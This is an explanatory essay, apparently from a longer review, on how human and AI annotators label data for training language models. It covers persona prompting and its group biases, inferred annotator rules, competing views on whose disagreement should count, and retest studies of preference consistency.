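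AI models also score answers against checklists, known as rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks whose answers a program can't check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used ordinary language models to apply the checklists. In *Rubricon* (2026), software also wrote the checklists, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used them to score a smaller model's answers to health questions during training. Experts' checklists were used only in the final test, which Gemini also scored, so the test could miss any bias in how Gemini applies a checklist.

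### Where an AI annotator's views come from

The views reflected in an AI model's labels come partly from its training text and partly from earlier human raters. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with US polls and found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. If such a model labels data for the next one, it can pass on the earlier raters' views even though the new project employs no raters.

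Written principles add the views of their authors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists five people as authors, together with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Outsiders can criticise a published constitution, but the model still has to interpret it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a principle that asks for answers encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People disagree about what these words require, so making the principle more precise would mean taking a side.

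Asking one model the same question a hundred times gives a more precise estimate of how that model answers, but it doesn't supply the missing opinions of other people.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Sociodemographic prompting tries to get other people's opinions from a single model. The prompt describes a person and asks how that person would label a text. Unlike models trained on annotators' labels, it needs no labels from the people it imitates. A typical prompt might read:

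> How toxic would a white woman aged 25 to 34, with a master's degree and liberal politics, find the comment below? Choose from: not toxic, slightly toxic, moderately toxic, very toxic, extremely toxic.

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested prompts like this with 17 models on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something). Two of the datasets recorded who the annotators were. The table shows how often the two best models predicted an individual annotator's label in those two datasets.

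| Model | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profile | Sentiment, text only | Sentiment, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 43% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| OPT-IML | 42% | 45% | 28% | 32% |

These gains are small, and accuracy is low even with a profile. About 52% of the toxicity labels were "not toxic" and 41% of the sentiment labels were "neutral", so always giving the most common label would have been right more often than either model. That strategy would never find a toxic comment, but the comparison shows that the models were far from imitating individual annotators.

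When Beck and colleagues took a majority vote over answers with five different profiles and compared it with the dataset's single label, the gains reached eight percentage points. These gains probably didn't come from representing the annotators. Five datasets had no annotator profiles, so the researchers borrowed profiles from the Kumar dataset, and OPT-IML's accuracy on one of the five still rose from 58% to 64%. Combining answers to five slightly different prompts may help regardless of whom the prompts describe. In stance detection, profiles mostly made the two models less accurate.

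Rephrasing the prompt's instruction without changing its meaning also altered up to 35% of OPT-IML's labels, so Beck and colleagues recommend testing several wordings before drawing conclusions from simulated annotators. Switching between InstructGPT and OPT-IML changed the mix of labels more than switching between a male and a female profile did.

### When a profile carries useful information

A profile can help only if the facts in it are related to how people answer. Hu and Collier found that such facts explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ten annotation datasets. They also tested whether six language models could use these facts, giving them the annotators' demographics and, where available, their attitudes and habits. The table shows the average error on two five-point scales, using 600 ratings from each dataset.

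| Model | *Annotators with Attitudes*, text only | With profile | Kumar dataset, text only | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 1.70 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

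Profiles reduced the average error by 0.14 points on *Annotators with Attitudes*, but over 90% of that reduction came from the Llama 2 base model, which had done very badly without them. GPT-4, the most accurate model, did slightly worse with them on both datasets.

Adding the profile reduced the average error on the Kumar dataset by 0.22 points, but the predictions explained no more of the variation in people's ratings. This can happen when a model's ratings are generally too high and the profile lowers all of them, which reduces the error even if the model has learned nothing about how annotators differ.

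Sociodemographic prompting worked much better on questions from a 2012 US election survey. Hu and Collier paired 21 questions with two amounts of background information, and compared the models with a regression fitted to people's real answers. One of the best models, Tulu 2 DPO, explained about 81% as much variation as the regression. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variation, the models often explained almost none. Nine of the ten annotation datasets fall below that level. A profile may therefore help a model simulate how someone voted but be nearly useless for predicting how they would rate a rude comment.

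### Which groups profiles help and hurt

The models in those two studies are now old, and both studies mainly measured accuracy over all annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues used newer models and looked at each group separately. They gave 23 open-weight models a profile with one or two attributes, such as "Black" or "Black woman", and calculated

effect of the profile = similarity to the group with the profile − similarity without it

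Similarity is a distance-based score on which 1 is a perfect match. Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which were further trained to follow requests, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

Profiles had a near-zero average effect on instruction-tuned models, but the effect differed between groups. They brought the models slightly closer to white annotators and men, but further from Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings. Asking a model to answer as a Black person reduced its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, which is equivalent to moving about 30% of its probability one point further away on the five-point scale. The reduction for Black women was 0.087. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but profiles didn't help them more than smaller models.

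To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, then compared that gap with how far the profile shifted the models' ratings. The figures below are for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change caused by the profile in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
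| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators by about half. They also treated women as more easily offended than average, although the women in the data were not.

Profiles can also improve the similarity score without reflecting how a group actually rates. Without profiles, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 compared with 0.58), so almost any increase improved the score. The Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings, even though Asian annotators gave below-average ratings. Only five of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average.

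### Caricature and missing variety

Critics say simulated groups are caricatures that exaggerate the differences between groups and erase the disagreements within them. The offensiveness ratings for Black and female profiles support the claim of exaggeration. But exaggeration doesn't explain why the Asian profile moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction, or why Hu and Collier found that profiles usually shifted a prediction only slightly. Profiles helped most where annotators disagreed slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and less where ratings covered the whole scale.

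A comment about abortion laws, discussed by Occhipinti and colleagues, illustrates the second part. The four women who rated it disagreed widely, but when given a female profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on the lowest point of the offensiveness scale and almost none on the top two points. One comment with four raters is weak evidence, but instruction-tuned models in general concentrated their probability on one or two answers. On a measure where 0 means complete certainty and 1 means an even spread over all five answers, they averaged 0.27, compared with 0.92 for base models. Hu and Collier suggest that language models tend to treat a group as if its members all thought alike, which is the ecological fallacy described earlier.

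### Inferring the rules an annotator follows

AI annotators disagree with one another even when they aren't asked to adopt different personas. Oesterling and colleagues had five models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family label AI responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the responses. A disagreement rate of 15% would give an alpha of about 0.70 if half of the responses were unsafe, but about 0.17 if only one in ten were. Some of the disagreement may be due to the instructions, since the dataset came without detailed guidelines.

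To find out what the annotators disagreed about, the researchers inferred each one's rules from its labels. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in the texts that bear on safety. The researchers merge similar ones, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder", into broader concepts, 483 in all.
2. Software records which concepts appear in each text.
3. A simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of concepts, lead a given annotator to answer "unsafe". If none of them is present, it predicts "safe".
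4. The researchers compare two annotators' lists to find rules that only one of them follows.

In a test with known answers, researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. On the drugs and weapons data, the inferred rules predicted the five models' labels with 71% to 83% accuracy. The rules were less good at identifying unsafe responses. They caught only 47% of those that one Qwen model had labelled unsafe.

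Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 123 human raters of chatbot conversations in DICES-350. Some raters had apparently misunderstood the task, since they called a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The safety experts had labelled these replies safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were. Better training could correct the misunderstanding, but resolving the other two disagreements requires a decision about the policy.

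The method also found rules that applied to one demographic group's majority label but not another's. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called this advice unsafe, but those with a high school education or less didn't.

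These examples suggest possible group differences but don't establish them. Among hundreds of pairs of labels, some will differ by chance, and a rule can fit just one conversation. Oesterling and colleagues checked that a group's distinctive rules applied to conversations where it disagreed with other groups, but the rules came from those same conversations. A rule learned from a chance difference could pass this check, so new conversations would provide a stronger test. They also warn against using the rules to predict individuals' decisions.

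### What an adequate stand-in would have to match

A model can match a group's average rating without representing the group. Suppose four members of a group each rate three comments from 0 to 4, and two models each produce four simulated ratings per comment.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
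| Model A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

Model A matches the group's overall average but doesn't distinguish a harmless comment from an extremely toxic one. Model B also matches the average for every comment, but its ratings don't show that the group is split over the first comment. An adequate substitute for the group would have to match both its ratings of individual items and the spread of opinion within it.

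Measuring the spread of opinion within a group takes many raters per item. If a group is evenly split on whether a comment is toxic, the share who call it toxic has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and seven with 50. Occhipinti and colleagues used texts with about six ratings each, from all groups together, so their results are stronger evidence about average shifts than about the spread within a group.

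With enough raters, a researcher could split the group at random and test whether the model predicts one half's ratings as well as the other half does. The model should also match the group's ratings better when given that group's profile than when given no profile or another group's. Otherwise, the improvement may come from a general shift in the model's ratings, as it did for politeness.

Even a model that passed these tests might not be able to simulate the individual members of a jury. If 20% of a group objects to each of ten comments, the objectors could be the same people every time or different people for each comment. The spread of ratings on each comment would be the same either way, so a researcher would also have to check whether each simulated person's ratings follow the same patterns across comments as a real person's.

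## When annotators' disagreement should count

A developer who knew exactly how every person would rate every item would still have to decide whose ratings to follow. Researchers have mostly not addressed that question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on modelling annotator disagreement, concludes that the field's assessment of fairness "remains descriptive rather than normative".

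Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a small religious minority, and 100 raters choose between two responses, a mild joke about the faith's fasting rules and a polite refusal. Sixty-five prefer the joke, but eight of the ten raters who belong to the faith prefer the refusal. How the developer should use these ratings depends on why it collected them.

### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. In that role, if the designers favour gentle jokes, the 35 raters who chose the refusal were wrong, and the company can overrule them. Annotators may instead provide evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority, like a small legislature, so that their decision binds the company even if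 no answer is correct. Coyne thinks annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound.

The table applies his account to the joke.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | Quality check | Combining the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Which response best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' labels and with one another | One label |
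| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, would this joke encourage harassment? | Agreement with one another | Usually one label |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people here find this joke offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | The share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke? | Neither kind of agreement | A voting rule, which needs its own justification |

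A majority is good evidence about a fact only if annotators tend to be right and their errors are largely independent. If 101 annotators are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if most of them don't know that a joke repeats an old taunt, they will make the same mistake, and recruiting more people like them won't correct it.

Some of the roles raters can play conflict with each other. A company that selects raters for agreement with its own staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can't then claim that the public approved the result. Coyne warns that such a claim would make the company seem less responsible for harm than it is. Vague instructions can also confuse raters about whose standards to apply. When OpenAI told raters to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some may have applied company policy,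 some their own standards and some their guess at public opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why raters often agree so little.

He classes jury learning as a use of authority, but it meets his conditions poorly because a practitioner decides the makeup of the jury and a model predicts the jurors' votes.

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing a role for each. For the joke, a sample of the public could report how offensive it is, the designers could decide how playful their product sounds, and a representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should tell offensive jokes on request. Someone must still decide how much each part counts. Coyne acknowledges this and says the same three roles apply to that decision, but this doesn't settle which role to choose.

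### One published standard

A company could write a rule, publish it and train annotators to apply it. The rule might allow jokes about beliefs and customs but not jokes that present believers as stupid or dangerous. The best argument for a written rule is that it treats faiths equally, whereas raters voting joke by joke could allow a joke about the minority faith and forbid the same joke about the majority's. The rule also protects the ten believers even if they would be outvoted.

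A published rule also makes the company more accountable, because users can quote it in complaints and the company can't blame its raters for the outcome. Coyne similarly argues that responsibility stays with developers when annotators only extend the developers' judgement, but is shared more widely when annotators supply evidence or hold authority. Raters can also apply a rule consistently, since detailed guidelines produced high agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

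But a few employees decide when a joke about a custom becomes a joke about the people who follow it. Coyne says this risks elitism and paternalism. He accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in how their chatbots talk, but that interest justifies controlling tone more than deciding what counts as an insult.

### Keeping every view

Perspectivism is the view that annotators' differing labels are information to preserve. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, researchers collect many labels per item but still reduce them to one, while in the strong version they keep all the labels through training or testing.

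Part of their case comes from medicine, where people expect objective answers. In one study they cite, specialists grading ovarian cancer slides agreed with a kappa of only 0.25. A doctor who sees a single confident label can't tell that colleagues would have disagreed about the slide. A system that kept every label for the joke could show that raters split 65 to 35 and that most believers objected. Basile and colleagues argue that a system trained on the majority label presents the majority's opinion as objective advice.

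They recommend at least 12 annotators for yes-or-no labels, so that a majority can be statistically significant. With 12 people, significance at the usual 5% level requires a split of 10 to 2 or better. Five people can't reach it even if they all agree. One weak method discards items without a significant majority, which would remove the jokes that people argue about.

Strong perspectivism avoids that loss, but it costs more and leaves no single correct label to test a model against. The chatbot also still has to tell the joke or decline. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that most models give one output, and that researchers have few ways to judge it except by comparing it with an aggregated label. Perspectivism is therefore more convincing as a rule about what to record than as a way to decide what a model should do.

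### Priority for the people affected

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues give two reasons for listening most to those affected. The first is that they may know things other annotators don't. Practitioners often call an annotator "biased" because their label is far from the average, but the average may be wrong if the other annotators don't know the background. A believer may recognise a taunt that 90 outsiders take for harmless teasing. The second reason is that the consequences are unequal. A user who is refused a joke loses a moment's amusement, while believers may have to live with the contempt that a bad joke encourages. The second reason applies even if everyone understands the joke equally well.

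Giving priority to the people affected requires a way to decide who they are. Two of the ten believers preferred the joke, and former members may have their own reasons to laugh about the faith they left. The same priority could also shield the clergy of a large and powerful church from satire. It creates work for the people it is meant to help, and Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues warn that collecting minority members' opinions can burden them unfairly if they get no better service in return.

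### Representing the whole population

If reasonable people disagree about the joke and no fact settles it, a fair procedure may be the best way to decide. Everyone lives in a society where the chatbot is used, so everyone has some claim to a say. A panel chosen by lottery, like the sortition panels described earlier, gives that say to ordinary people instead of to the company's employees or people who sign up for labelling jobs. People who lose the vote can still accept that the process was fair.

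Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues, because a group that loses one vote can win another. A religious minority may never win on jokes about its own faith. If it holds ten of a panel's 100 seats and eight of its members object to a joke, they need 43 of the other 90 votes to reach a majority. Coyne mentions the view that small groups should have some influence beyond their numbers, but giving them that influence moves the panel away from strict representation. The company must also choose which population the panel represents. A panel of Americans has no obvious standing to decide what a chatbot tells people in India.

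These positions conflict less if they apply at different stages. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them. Similarly, for religious jokes, believers could explain the likely harm, a public panel could set the rule, and trained annotators could apply it. Disagreement would then count much more when the panel writes the rule than when annotators apply it.

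### Choices that may not be preferences

A more basic objection is that some recorded choices don't express anyone's view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on 60 years of behavioural research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists have also shown that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether responses reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

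They sort responses into four types. Each example consists of two or more scores, on a scale up to 100, that one PRISM participant gave to the same exchange.

| Type | Example | Scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Preference built on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
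| Fault in the measurement | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 | Use for training |

The researchers propose four tests. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two responses, or compare a person's answers to several items about the same value. Someone who objects to the fasting joke on Monday should usually still object on Friday, whether it appears first or second, and should react somewhat similarly to comparable jokes.

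The evidence that ratings fail these tests is mixed. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of closely matching exchanges (20%) got scores from the same person that differed by at least 15 points. An appendix gives about 55%, probably because it matches prompts without requiring matching responses. Since participants rated several answers to the same message, that method would count an ordinary preference between answers as inconsistency. Only 44 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of those 44 as showing no real attitude, but they had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the figure can't show how common the problem is.

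The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The rate was 24% for the reactor pair but 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, so the effect of wording depends on the subject.

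Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix counts 17 changed prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half does. A bigger concern is that the measure of inconsistency could penalise people for making sensible distinctions. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within one theme with the spread across random prompts. Someone who accepts a joke about a bishop's hat but objects to one about a massacre would have widely spread ratings on religion, and the filter could remove them. The less consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so removing them makes the standard stricter. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

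### What happens when people answer twice

Having annotators label the same items again gives better evidence, but this is rare. According to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, reported whether annotators gave the same labels the second time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, only one response drew on personal memories. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later.

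| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The margins of error are at least ±13 percentage points for strong preferences and ±18 for slight ones, so the gap between them could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so not every change was a reversal.

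A figure of 58.6% looks close to a coin toss, but it can come from a real, weak preference. If a person chooses one response with probability p each time, the chance of the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.586 when p is about 0.71. A reward model can learn from many such choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when people have weak preferences, but not when they have no preference or respond to the wording.

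The largest retest concerns moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six scenarios repeated twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a scenario involved more trade-offs. By the formula above, someone who does so 20% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time. The study excluded people who failed attention checks or dropped out early, and they would probably have changed their answers more.

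An annotator may change an answer by mistake or because their view has become clearer. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect those that reflect a clearer view, but the researchers conclude that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

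Annotators may also be learning the task. When two annotators rescored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (r = 0.678) than with their own earlier ones. Some of that was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen many of the texts for their large initial disagreements, which tend to shrink on a second measurement. Other tasks give steadier results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), repeated ratings of paired responses changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, even with the order reversed.

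Repeated items add little enough work for ordinary projects to use them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But if someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, 20 repeats measure that rate only to within about 18 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch many people who click at random, but not to rank the rest reliably.

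### Separating mistakes from values

Repeated ratings can't reveal a consistent mistake, because a rater who thinks the task is to judge the user's request instead of the chatbot's reply will make the same error every time. Statistical models have a similar limit. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides label variation into the difficulty of items, the strictness of annotators and patterns of agreement between them, and treats stable patterns as differences in interpretation. But two people who misread an instruction in the same way would also agree reliably, so the model could count their error as a difference in interpretation.

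Asking annotators to explain their labels can expose such mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label. At least a month later, the four anonymously reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own. For one item, they had to judge whether newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5, given a sentence saying that they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator had answered yes, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four, including the annotator who wrote it, rejected that explanation in the review.

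Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Removing the rest raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and 37.6% of the 500 items contained at least one label that the annotators who chose it no longer supported. Items still had 1.5 different labels on average, so much of the variation remained. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69. This rise is partly automatic, since the filter removes what others disagree with. The filter would also be dangerous for the joke, where a majority unfamiliar with the fast might reject a believer's sound explanation.

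The words annotators highlight can give a quicker clue to why they disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared the words annotators marked as the reason for their label on posts they had split between "hateful" and "offensive". The overlap was 0.586 for people who chose different labels and 0.568 for people who chose the same one, on a scale where 1 means identical highlights. This suggests that the people who disagreed noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. But similar highlights don't rule out a misreading, because someone who misses a post's irony may highlight the same slur as someone who understands it.

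Annotators may give reasons for a label that didn't drive their choice. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they decided. Stated reasons are therefore better for finding obvious slips than for proving that a disagreement comes from values. Explanations also take annotators much longer to give than labels.

Clearer instructions can resolve a misunderstanding, but they can also hide a disagreement about values, as Aroyo and Welty objected. Under a rule allowing jokes about customs, a believer who objects to the fasting joke must mark it acceptable. A developer could ask two questions: whether the rule allows the joke, and whether the chatbot should tell it. Disagreement about the first question suggests an unclear rule or a mistake, while disagreement about the second may reflect values. The two questions can affect each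 other, though. In a study that Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe, people were less likely to say something broke a rule than to say it had the features the rule prohibited.

Outright mistakes may account for only a minority of disagreements between annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases.

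A disagreement can be stable, sincere and free of misunderstanding and still not deserve weight. Suppose a rater always enjoys jokes about a minority faith, always objects to the same jokes about their own, and says openly that the minority deserves mockery. A survey of public opinion should record this preference, but a company applying an equal-treatment rule should disregard it. A public panel would have to count the rater's vote unless its terms of reference ruled out unequal treatment from the start.
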